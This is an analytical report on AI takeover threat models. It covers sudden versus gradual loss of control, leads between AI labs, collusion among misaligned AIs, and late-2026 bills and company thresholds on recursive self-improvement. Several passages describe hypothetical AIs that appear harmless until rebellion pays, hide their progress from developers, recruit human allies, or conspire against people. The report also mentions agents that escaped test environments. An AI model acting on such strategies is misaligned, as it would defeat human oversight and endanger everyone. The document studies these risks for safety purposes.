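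She was answering Harms's claim that a failed attempt by a weaker AI might be informative but wouldn't give people real experience with an AI strong enough to win. That is true by definition, but it doesn't settle how useful the information would be.

Continuous progress can also be fast. Harms notes that *AI 2027* extrapolates from fairly smooth trends and still ends in an intelligence explosion. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, by the time a six-month safety study is finished, the newest model has more than three times the time horizon of the model studied. For a year-long study, it has ten times the time horizon. People could have access to every intermediate version and still not have time to learn from it.

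### How slow growth could end in a sudden seizure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known account of a takeover after gradual progress. He described a world that has come to rely on AI for most of its work, and thought catastrophe probably wouldn't come from one powerful AI surprising its makers.

One problem in that world is that AI is best at goals that are easy to measure. For example, a system trained to reduce reported crime may learn to discourage people from reporting crimes instead of preventing them. For a while people notice such problems and correct them. Eventually the systems become too complicated for anyone to follow, and people gradually lose their influence over where society is going, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

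Training may also produce AI systems that seek influence for themselves. At first they gain it by being useful and appearing harmless, though some occasionally fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. But once society depends on AI so much that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, the influence-seeking ones no longer gain anything by behaving well. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few failures, which put other systems in unfamiliar situations where they fail too. Within a short time, people permanently lose control.

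The suddenness comes from correlated failures. Suppose there are 1,000 automated systems and each has a 1% chance of failing in any month. If they fail independently, about ten fail every month, people get plenty of practice repairing them, and there is practically no chance that even 50 will fail at once. If they all fail for the same reason, there is a 1% chance each month that all 1,000 will fail together and a 99% chance that none will. The average number of failures is the same, but there is a 55% chance of going five years without any.

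The same is true of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025) examine using several protections against unsafe AI so that some can fail without disaster. This works less well the more correlated the failures are. Three protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in 1,000 times if they were independent, but once in ten if the same weakness caused every failure.

Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's scenario, warned readers not to overlook military force. By that stage, any army that matters would consist of robots, so AI could defeat humans even if they all united against it. Christiano also describes a version without open violence, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that nobody carries it out.

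Karnofsky gives another reason on Cold Takes that a takeover could be sudden. Civil wars and revolutions usually have some warning signs, but people go from not fighting to fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to coordinate and win. He thinks AI might do the same.

A takeover could be sudden even if AI improved gradually, because an AI could cooperate until attempting a takeover became better for it than its best peaceful option. If it will act only when its chance of success is above 60%, and that chance is rising by two percentage points a month, it cooperates fully at 59% and rebels a month later at 61%, even though its ability has barely changed.

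When each rebel waits for others, tiny differences can matter even more. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot whatever happens, another will riot if one person already is, a third if two are, and so on, up to one who will riot if 99 are. Everybody ends up rioting. But if the person who was waiting for one rioter now waits for two, only one person riots. Somebody watching the crowd beforehand could hardly tell which would happen.

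AI systems that are copies of one model may all be willing to rebel at the same moment, with no smaller rebellion first. A more varied population would probably include some systems that rebelled too early and failed. Variety therefore gives people a better chance of a warning, as long as the early failures don't encourage other systems to rebel.

### Losing control before anyone seizes it

In *What failure looks like*, people have lost most of their power before the disaster makes the loss obvious. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the important date is therefore the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer make much difference. That point may come years before AI openly rules.

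In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and other developers will soon release their own. In another, fairly weak AI makes so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing it down or keeping it out of powerful positions. In a third, AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that governments can't take the danger seriously, although AI is not yet very capable at anything else.

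In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano described how a takeover might happen through mass delegation. Once people have handed their work to 100 billion AI workers, he said, it is too late to turn back, because the workers together are much more powerful than humans and could stop anyone who tried to remove them. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano added that people now have to understand a job quite well before they can give it to AI. If AI takes over the task of understanding jobs too, the world could become hard for people to understand.

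Kokotajlo accepts that people might lose influence over several years rather than on a single day. In that case, only the visible seizure at the end would be sudden. People would have had years to prevent it, but they might not have noticed they were losing influence, or might have been earning too much to want to stop.

Some of Harms's readers go further and reject the idea that any one AI will be decisive. They expect successive waves of AI systems to take on more and more responsibility, with people correcting mistakes between waves. If people could correct those mistakes, there might never be a fatal first attempt. But if each wave made the world harder to change, people could eventually lose the ability to correct mistakes, even after having many chances early on.

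### Christiano's warning in November 2026

On November 9, 2026, Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if developers go as fast as possible.

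In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked Christiano about the risk over the next year alone. Christiano said it was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. The two estimates are consistent, because a constant risk of about 21% a year compounds to about 50% over three years.

Christiano is known for a story about gradual progress, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main worry in the very short term is the automation of AI development, which could rapidly increase the labour going into AI research. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises a scenario in which a company's AI agents gain control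 of it, billions of copies spread through the internet's infrastructure, and they then overthrow the US government.

Christiano seems to have changed his mind about how fast AI will improve, and much less about what would happen at each speed. He wrote in 2019 that with a fast enough takeoff he would expect something closer to the popular image of one AI surprising its makers, and that he was scared even if people had several years.

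His warning is therefore evidence that recursive self-improvement may be the most likely route to takeover in the near future, but not that it is the only route. Researchers disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance of one before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert, while Ege Erdil gives about 20%. They agree that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

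### Warnings, failed attempts and defences

People who are more optimistic about gradual progress expect it to frighten the public into acting. Kraus thinks the years before superintelligence could bring lost jobs, scams, autonomous weapons and perhaps bioterrorism, and that public alarm could lead to regulation. He finds it implausible that Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis while the world still has no meaningful AI laws, Sable's developer does no real safety testing, and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague.

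Events have partly supported Kraus. By the time AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, METR had spent months inside Anthropic, and AISI was testing new models' ability to hack. A real Sable would have had more people looking for it than the fictional one did. But companies were still building more capable models, so this attention had not yet led to the kind of response he hopes for.

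There had also been more direct warnings. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) begins with AI agents that had escaped their test environments, hacked companies and probed government websites. Steckler takes these incidents seriously but doubts that they lead to AI overthrowing governments.

Steckler once commanded a military company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of its equipment needs people to operate it. The military also changes slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. AI could seize the military's weapons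 only after the military had replaced many of them with automated ones, and Steckler expects the world to become more alert to the danger in the meantime.

This is a strong argument against a takeover by military force within a year. It is weaker against the slow scenario Christiano described in 2019, because slow progress would give armies time to automate too. People might use an extra ten years to build better defences, or to put AI in charge of the defences they have. Steckler thinks the military is unlikely to hand over that much control, but it would be under a lot of pressure to do so if a rival already had.

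Warnings may also be less useful than they sound. Christiano worried in 2019 that if people were good at stopping small failures early, there might be no medium-sized ones to frighten them into a response that required sacrifices. According to Gibbs, Christiano added in his 2026 lectures that AI could recruit human allies and create confusion. If a government tried to shut AI down, an ordinary person might not know whether the problem was the AI or a government abusing it.

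Even people who understand the danger may not be able to act together. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, governments and much of the public know that something is badly wrong. But everyone decides under time pressure, and each decision is understandable given what that person knows and wants. The result resembles the start of the First World War, and at least one of the many things that could go wrong ends in irreversible catastrophe.

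A critic of Karnofsky's comparison with civil wars points out that people can also start fighting quickly. An AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, so people would have a stronger common interest than the two sides in most civil wars. That should help them resist once it is clear what is happening, but it would help much less if they found out only after AI controlled the communications and weapons they needed.

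### Evidence that would help to decide

Developers could test whether safety lessons carry over from one generation of AI to the next by applying the methods that worked on an older model, unchanged, to each newer one and counting how many of the old problems came back. If the results got slightly worse each time, people could reasonably hope to keep up. If a method worked on five generations and failed completely on the sixth, gradual improvement in ability would offer much less protection. Some tests would have to be unrecognisable to the models, since good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model behaves otherwise.

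To measure correlated failure, researchers could put many different AI systems through the same simulated emergencies and count how often they failed together. If 5% of systems failed on average, but nearly all of them failed in some emergencies, the average would greatly understate the danger.

Failed takeover attempts would be the most striking evidence for the optimists' view, especially if clumsy attempts came well before competent ones. The absence of any attempt is harder to interpret. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is aligned, a 25% chance that it is misaligned and patient, and a 25% chance that it is misaligned and impatient. Suppose they also think the chance of a year without an attempt is 99% if AI is aligned, 95% if it is misaligned and patient, and 30% if it is misaligned and impatient. After a year without an attempt, they should lower the chance that AI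 is misaligned and impatient to about 9%. But they should still think aligned AI is only about 2.1 times as likely as patient, misaligned AI, up from twice as likely at the start.

People could look for Kokotajlo's point of no return by running drills without AI. A bank, hospital or military unit could switch its AI off for a day each year and record what stopped working and how long its staff took to get it working again without AI. If the recovery time grew from an hour to a week over several years, people would be losing the ability to do without AI, even if every AI system still followed orders.

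## Whether fast self-improvement without a large lead would lead to takeover

Very fast progress might happen without a takeover. Suppose recursive self-improvement works as well as anyone has predicted, and three companies go through it within a few weeks of one another. Each company's AI would be far more capable than people, but it would face two others about as capable as itself.

Bostrom thinks two projects are very unlikely to go through a takeoff at the same time if it lasts days or weeks, because the leader would almost certainly finish before anybody else began. If a takeoff lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time, and if it lasts months, they may or may not overlap.

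### How speed turns months into an advantage

Bostrom's range of 1 to 60 months between first and second place comes from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both badly wanted. The middle column gives his estimates, and the last column shows how much AI would advance during each gap at METR's latest pace, with the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

| Technology | Gap between first and second country | Leader's advantage at that pace |
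|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months | about 12,500-fold |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months | about 1,000-fold |
| Satellite launch | 4 months | 2.2-fold |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month | 1.2-fold |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months | 2.2-fold |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 months | about 100,000-fold |

The last column assumes that both projects follow the same path, one of them *L* months later. If ability doubles every *d* months, then

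leader's ability / follower's ability = 2^(*L*/*d*)

At the present pace, a three-month lead is less than one doubling of capability, so the leader is only 1.8 times as capable as the follower. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to half a month, the same three months would contain six doublings, and the leader would be 64 times as capable.

Bostrom expects imitation to hold the leader back only up to a point, because a project that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's work well enough to copy it. He also thinks a project run by an AI might leak less information than a company does, because the AI's parts, unlike employees, have no reason to leave for a competitor.

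But secrecy doesn't stop other people from having the same idea. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics found both independently by 1978.

### From ability to power

An AI 64 times as capable as its nearest rival would not be 64 times as powerful. Nobody knows how much a longer time horizon would help an AI win a war. The leading AI might also start with only a small share of the world's power.

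In Grace's reading group, Christiano pointed out that even a 1,000-fold gain in productivity would leave a billion-dollar project smaller than the world's armed forces. Those forces cost roughly $3 trillion a year. The comparison is less reassuring now that large AI companies spend far more than a billion dollars. A company spending $50 billion a year would need only a 60-fold gain to match the world's military spending. A 64-fold lead would be just enough, while a 1.8-fold lead would make the company's spending worth about $90 billion.

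This calculation favors the company because it assumes that productivity rises in proportion to ability. Christiano also thought AI was better suited to producing things than to fighting, so governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to seize everyone else's. That makes a lot of sense for a company operating openly, but an AI that concealed its strength would give governments less reason to act.

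Nuclear weapons make it hard to turn ability into power. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other country's nuclear arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage in return. AI might help it find submarines and mobile launchers, aim missiles more precisely and shoot down missiles fired in retaliation. But the state would have to build and deploy the systems to do this, including a great deal of equipment in space.

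If AI designed such a system in a week but factories needed a year to build it, a rival three months behind would have most of that year to notice the launches and respond. If the rival only copied the design, the leader would still have a working system three months before anyone else, and would have to win in that time.

It would also have to be confident that an attack would succeed. Two guests on a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez argue that AI may make a first strike more effective without making it safe to attempt, because nobody can rehearse one against the real target. They think destroying 95% of an arsenal would leave the stakes much as they are now, since a country with 400 warheads would still have 20. They regard hacking as the most plausible way to cut leaders off from their weapons, because an attacker can't reach command bunkers 700 metres underground but can reach the networks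 that connect them.

Twenty surviving nuclear warheads, enough to deter nearly any government, might not deter a misaligned AI, which might not care about the loss of cities as long as enough chips and power stations survived.

Grace's readers discussed the historical examples of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Critics replied that the Spaniards had help from epidemics, hostages and many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which took its strategy from the AI. People might discover that the AI was in charge only when the war ended.

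The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted 49 months, is an example on the other side. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive advantage during that time and didn't use it. One of Grace's readers doubted that it had such an advantage, since the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would probably have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

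### Whether improvements stay inside one project

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed what affects the gap between the best competitor and the second best. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks when competitors can see what the others are doing, use the same technical standards or buy from each other. He thought early life on Earth had wiped out every alternative, whereas farming and industry had spread their benefits more evenly, mainly because information had become much harder to contain.

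Applied to AI, his argument depends on the difference between a system's architecture, meaning its few most basic design choices, and its content, meaning the many smaller parts and the knowledge it accumulates. If AI improves mainly by adding content, and developers share standards that let them use each other's work, the whole industry could grow extremely fast with no project far ahead.

A runaway winner would need a series of deep insights into architecture. Hanson imagined twenty of them, each doubling the system's effectiveness and helping it find the next. Together they would make the system about a million times more effective, which he thought was still far from enough, and he saw no sign in AI research that such a series existed.

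Yudkowsky replied that AI systems can't easily share content, because two AIs that see their first apple will represent it so differently that neither can use the other's concept. He also pointed out that any number of projects can use the same design, but an AI that seized the world's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs out of them.

Hanson looks closer to the truth about the AI built since. The leading language models have much the same basic design, run on similar chips and learn from much of the same text. A developer can also train one model on another's answers, which transfers some knowledge between them even if their internals are incompatible.

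But companies share less than Hanson hoped. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report suggest that the company thinks it has secrets worth keeping, and that its competitors could use them quickly if they leaked.

### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake in it

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world, even accepting for the sake of argument Christiano's slogan that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He was disagreeing with the many people who expect gradual progress and conclude from arguments like Hanson's that no single project could win.

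Kokotajlo's argument starts from how quickly weapons went out of date. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He compares military strength using the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier.

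No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. But if history ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 4 months to 3 years would be worth as much, and technology projects sometimes get that far ahead.

Kokotajlo then had to explain how one project could stay ahead of a world that produces far more ideas than it does. Suppose the leading project makes 12 discoveries a month and keeps them secret, the second makes 10 and keeps them secret, and everyone else makes 200 and publishes them. After ten months the leader can use 2,120 discoveries and the second project 2,100. The leader has the most, although it made only about 5% of them, and its lead in discoveries grows every month. (In this example the lead is also less than 1% of what both projects know.)

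He expected the leader's secrets to last long enough. Spies and leakers are people in human institutions, so he saw no reason for them to become 10 or 100 times faster as everything else did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its bomb four years after the United States. He also thought the leader wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since DeepMind had gone years without making a profit.

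Christiano objected that a project that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on more research and will overtake one that doesn't sell. In an economy growing that fast, investors rich enough to support a secretive project one year would be relatively poor a few years later. Kokotajlo found this persuasive for companies, but answered that a government could tax the booming economy to fund a secret project. Another reader noted that a company can sell the use of a product without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. AI companies now do the same with their models, which weakens Christiano's objection.

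Kokotajlo eventually found a different mistake, which he explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage) and in a warning added to the original post. He had confused a lead in ideas, meaning the secret ideas that a project has and its rivals lack, with a lead in clock time, meaning how long the rivals will take to catch up. His historical argument needs a lead in clock time, but hoarding produces a lead in ideas.

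He uses two cars to explain the difference. Suppose one car is 10 kilometres ahead and both are doing 50 kilometres an hour, so the second is 12 minutes behind. If both accelerate to 500 kilometres an hour at the same moment, the first is still 10 kilometres ahead, but the second is only 72 seconds behind. If instead each car accelerates when it reaches a certain bridge, the second stays 12 minutes behind and the distance between them grows to 100 kilometres.

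The same distinction decides what happens to the ratio in the formula above. Suppose the leading AI project is six months ahead and ability doubles every 3.6 months, which makes the leader 3.2 times as capable. Then AI makes research ten times as fast:

| What speeds up | Lead in clock time | Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's research, at the same moment | 18 days | 11 days | still 3.2-fold |
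| Each project's research, when its own AI is good enough | 6 months | 11 days | about 100,000-fold |

Kokotajlo described a takeoff in which new technology speeds up everyone at once, but then gave the leader the advantage from the bottom row. He still believes that a soft takeoff *can* lead to a decisive advantage, but he thinks his argument for it supports nearly the opposite conclusion. A lead shrinks more on its own when the acceleration is more widely shared.

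During fast self-improvement, a three-month lead would be worth years of progress only if it stayed three months long. Recursive self-improvement inside one project would keep it that long, because a rival doesn't get the speed-up until its own AI is equally good. But if the leader sells its best AI to everyone, including researchers at rival companies, it gives away much of the speed-up.

### Arriving in a world that already has powerful AI

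In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) expects AI research to speed up through many specialised tools and services, with no single system rewriting itself. These services would reach superhuman levels in one field after another, and people could use them for any purpose. In his view, by the time anyone could build a dangerous self-improving agent, the world would already have services with comparable abilities.

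Drexler says an AI has a supercapability if it is far better at something, such as hacking, than the best humans are today. It has what Bostrom calls a superpower only if everyone else is far behind it. The same AI could therefore take over if its rivals were much less capable, but cause only ordinary harm if they had similar abilities.

Drexler also describes how people might prepare by setting some AI systems to design attacks and others to design defences. They could continue until the defences won by a wide margin, then install those defences before anyone built a hostile AI. Defenders could also give themselves far more computing power than any plausible attacker, and watch for dangerous physical equipment instead of trying to work out every AI's intentions. Some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security.

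He doesn't claim that this will happen, and he accepts that applying AI to AI research could open a large gap between first and second place. The world he describes is safe because it has prepared. The real world still needs much more preparation, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network and many real networks are probably easier to break into.

Installing defences also takes time, and self-improvement makes the delay more dangerous. Suppose a bank or an army needs six months to install a defence designed with the best AI available. At the present pace of progress, an attacker could be using an AI 3.2 times as capable as the one that designed the defence by the time it is installed. If self-improvement shortened the doubling time to half a month, the attacker's AI could be about 4,000 times as capable.

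The attacker in this example has no lead over other AI projects. Three companies could be level with each other, and each of their AIs could still be far ahead of the defences that people had installed. This seems to be the best argument that fast self-improvement could be enough for a takeover by itself. Drexler would answer that AI can also speed up installing defences, which is plausible for software but much less so for anything that people have to manufacture, approve or learn to use.

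### How far ahead the leaders are in late 2026

The gap between the United States and China is the easiest to estimate. Epoch AI found at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Chinese models were still some months behind late in 2026.

The gaps between the top American companies are probably shorter. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both departed from AISI's trend in hacking ability at around the same time in 2026, which would be surprising if either company were a year ahead. One to three months seems a reasonable guess, though which company is ahead may depend on the ability measured.

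These comparisons use public models, and the leading companies all have better ones that they have not released. Public comparisons give the right gap if companies wait equally long before releasing a model. But if one company waits five months and its competitor waits one, the first is really four months ahead when their public models look equally good. A company that stopped releasing its best models would gain because outsiders would underestimate its lead and rivals could no longer use its newest AI in their own research.

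The table shows how much leads of these sizes would be worth at three speeds, if they stayed the same in clock time.

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every month | Every half month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 7 months | 3.8-fold | 128-fold | about 16,000-fold |

At the current pace, none of these leads looks nearly large enough for one AI to defeat the others and everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the "The Free World Must Prevail" chapter of *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. All the gaps in the table are shorter. They would become dangerous only if self-improvement made progress several times faster and the gains stayed inside the projects that achieved them.

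Companies can also give up a lead by slowing down, and a delay of the same length sets them back much further during an intelligence explosion than before one. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. That delay would set a company back by a factor of about 1.3 at the current pace, but by a factor of nearly 7 with a doubling every half month.

### Theft and sabotage

Rivals could act before a leader pulls away. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would sabotage the AI projects of any country that seemed close to using superintelligence to dominate the rest. States could start by spying on a project, then hack it to corrupt its training runs, and as a last resort attack its data centres. The three call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction" and expect the threat of sabotage to deter states from racing for dominance, much as the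 threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, compares the incentives in an AI race to those of the early Cold War in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten). A country that learns its enemy will have nuclear weapons next year can surrender or try something desperate to prevent it. If superintelligence is equally decisive, China might consider striking American data centres if it were three months behind.

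Sabotage would make one AI less likely to win through a long lead, but only if rivals recognised the danger in time. If the AI's abilities doubled every half month, a government that spent one month confirming its spies' report and another choosing a response would face an AI 16 times as capable as the one in the report. A misaligned AI would also have good reason to hide its progress from its developers, and if it did, foreign spies who stole the developers' reports would be misled too.

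A war over data centres could also give an AI opportunities to take over. Both sides would want to give AI more control of weapons and cyberdefence, and people might blame each other for anything the AI did.

A rival can catch up faster by stealing the leader's AI than by doing its own research. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the same model immediately. If the theft happens two weeks after training ends, the leader is only two weeks ahead, even if the model took years to develop. The thief still needs enough chips to run the model and may not know how to build the next one. One reader of Kokotajlo's post doubted that a few months would be long enough to learn to use stolen source code as skilfully as the people who wrote it. Someone else replied that AI would speed up this learning too.

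Stealing an AI restores the balance between human rivals, but it may do nothing to check a misaligned AI, because the stolen copy has the same goals as the original. Two governments could each believe they had caught up with the other while both relied on the same untrustworthy system.

### When no single AI needs a lead

As Karnofsky pointed out, a takeover doesn't require any project to have a lead if the AIs of several projects side together against people. Such an alliance is more likely if the AIs are misaligned for the same reasons. If three companies each have a 30% chance of building a misaligned AI, the chance that all three build one is 2.7% if the risks are independent, but could be 30% if the companies share a flawed training method. The imitation and shared standards that Hanson expected to keep competitors level would also make their AIs more likely to have the same faults.

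Misaligned AIs might still not trust each other, because any of them might gain by reporting a plot. Suppose an AI values a share of control of the world at 50, continuing to do its job at 20 and a failed plot at 0. Joining a plot with a 60% chance of success is then worth 30, which is better than doing its job. If people offered an informer something worth 35 and the AI believed them, it should report the plot instead. An AI that expected the plot to succeed anyway would have less reason to accept the offer.

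Drexler argues that collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. Developers can give systems different training and information, have them compete to find one another's mistakes, and keep earlier versions for comparison. In his scheme, each system does a limited task and has no long-term aims that a conspiracy could serve. That is a good reason to design AI this way, but many companies now sell agents that work for long periods, remember what they have done and communicate with other agents, all of which makes collusion easier to sustain.

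The AIs could also take over without trusting each other, then make a deal once people had lost control, as allies do after winning a war. They might instead fight each other, but that would do little to help people if neither side supported them.

An AI might not need to be the strongest to win. One reader of Kokotajlo's post argued that several AIs could hold a decisive advantage at once, just as the United States and the Soviet Union could both destroy much of humanity. If attacking is much easier than defending, even the third-strongest AI may win by striking first. This uses Bostrom's term loosely, since two powers can't both dominate the world, but the danger is real because AIs that are evenly matched each have the reason to hurry that Sotala described.

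### Measuring leads and what they are worth

The most useful measurement would be the lead, in calendar time, between companies' best internal models as progress speeds up. METR or a government institute could give the same tests to several companies' unreleased models every few months and record how long each company took to match the leader's last score. If the doubling time for capability fell from 3.6 months to 1.8 and a three-month lead fell to a month and a half, the leader would remain 1.8 times as capable as the runner-up, and Hanson would be right that growth is shared. If the lead stayed at three months, the ratio would rise to 3.2, and further acceleration would keep increasing it. The returns to research, *r*, could be the same in both cases, so measuring *r* alone would not distinguish them.

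In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale suggests questions to ask about any proposed method of using an AI's abilities to take control of the world. Could one person with access to the AI use the method, or only a country? Does it need materials that others can track, such as enriched uranium or a biology laboratory, or just a computer? How long would somebody have to control the AI before the method worked, and what could stop them? A method that needs only a computer and a few hours requires almost no lead, while one that needs a year of construction is dangerous only if the leader stays ahead for that long or hides what it is building.

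Researchers could test part of this by staging attacks on a realistic network with human staff. They would keep the defenders' AI fixed and give the attackers a model one month newer, then three, then six, until the attackers usually won. If one month were enough, even closely matched projects would endanger everyone who updated their defences slowly. If attackers with a year's advantage still lost to well-prepared defenders, a takeover through hacking would require a much larger lead than any company appears to have.

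Tests for collusion would need models from different companies. Researchers could give the models a shared task in which they would all score better by deceiving the person in charge, let them exchange messages, and reward any model that reported the others. The researchers could compare groups of identical models with mixed groups and vary the size of the reward. Models that recognised the test might behave better than usual, so frequent reporting would be only weak evidence of safety. It would be a serious warning if models often colluded despite a generous reward for reporting.

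## What laws and company rules aimed at self-improvement would cover

By late 2026, politicians, scientists and AI companies had proposed or adopted rules about AI that improves AI. Such rules can prevent only takeovers that depend on self-improvement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years is 20%, with 12 percentage points coming from self-improvement and 8 from other routes. A ban on self-improvement that worked perfectly would lower the risk by less than 12 points, because in some of the futures where self-improvement would have led to a takeover, people would build an equally dangerous AI a little later without it. If that happened in a third of those futures, the risk would fall to 12% rather than 8%.

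### The bills in Congress

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X in November 2026, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, he later said that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to a much broader bill, so it is still unclear which research the skinny bill would forbid.

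Another Democrat, Ro Khanna, announced a similar plan in September. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

The broader bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines in two ways. An AI counts as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or if people could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition would cover AI that only matches people, including the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario. The second depends on what an AI can do, regardless of how it gained that ability.

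The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The department could decide what counts as "advanced" and change that definition as AI improved (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

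The bill covers self-improvement through a list of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying an AI with even one of them, even for use only inside a company. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Taken literally, this covers AI-accelerated research as well as a full self-improvement loop. Reason points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their account the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use.

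Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Congress that Republicans controlled in September. It gained support after the Democrats won a majority in November, though Wilkins doubts whether moderates will back it. Some people who want regulation also oppose it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) he objects to a permanent ban by one country alone.

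### The Beijing red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and signed a statement of "red lines" for AI. One is that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This includes making exact copies and building new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Other red lines cover seeking power, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deceiving developers.

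The statement has no legal force, and what it would forbid depends largely on what counts as approval and help. If a company tells its AI to design a successor, a person has approved the work. If somebody approved each new generation with a single click, the loop could run at nearly full speed without clearly breaking the rule. The rule would slow the loop only if people had to understand each step before approving it.

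### Thresholds in company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that list dangerous levels of AI ability and the precautions the company will take at each. All three frameworks include the ability to do AI research.

In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the lower threshold was AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The higher one was an observed or projected speed-up that would fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 average rate into one year. Anthropic estimated that this meant increasing effective training compute about 1,000-fold in a year instead of 35-fold.

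Under OpenAI's framework of the same year, an AI would reach the lower threshold if it helped as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It would reach the higher threshold, "Critical", if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind had one threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress and another for AI that could replace any team at Google working on better AI, at about the same cost.

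For the most part, these thresholds require a company to protect its models better against theft and misuse, and don't forbid it from using AI for AI research. OpenAI does promise to halt development at the Critical level until it has worked out adequate safeguards. Each company decides whether it has reached a threshold and can rewrite its own policy.

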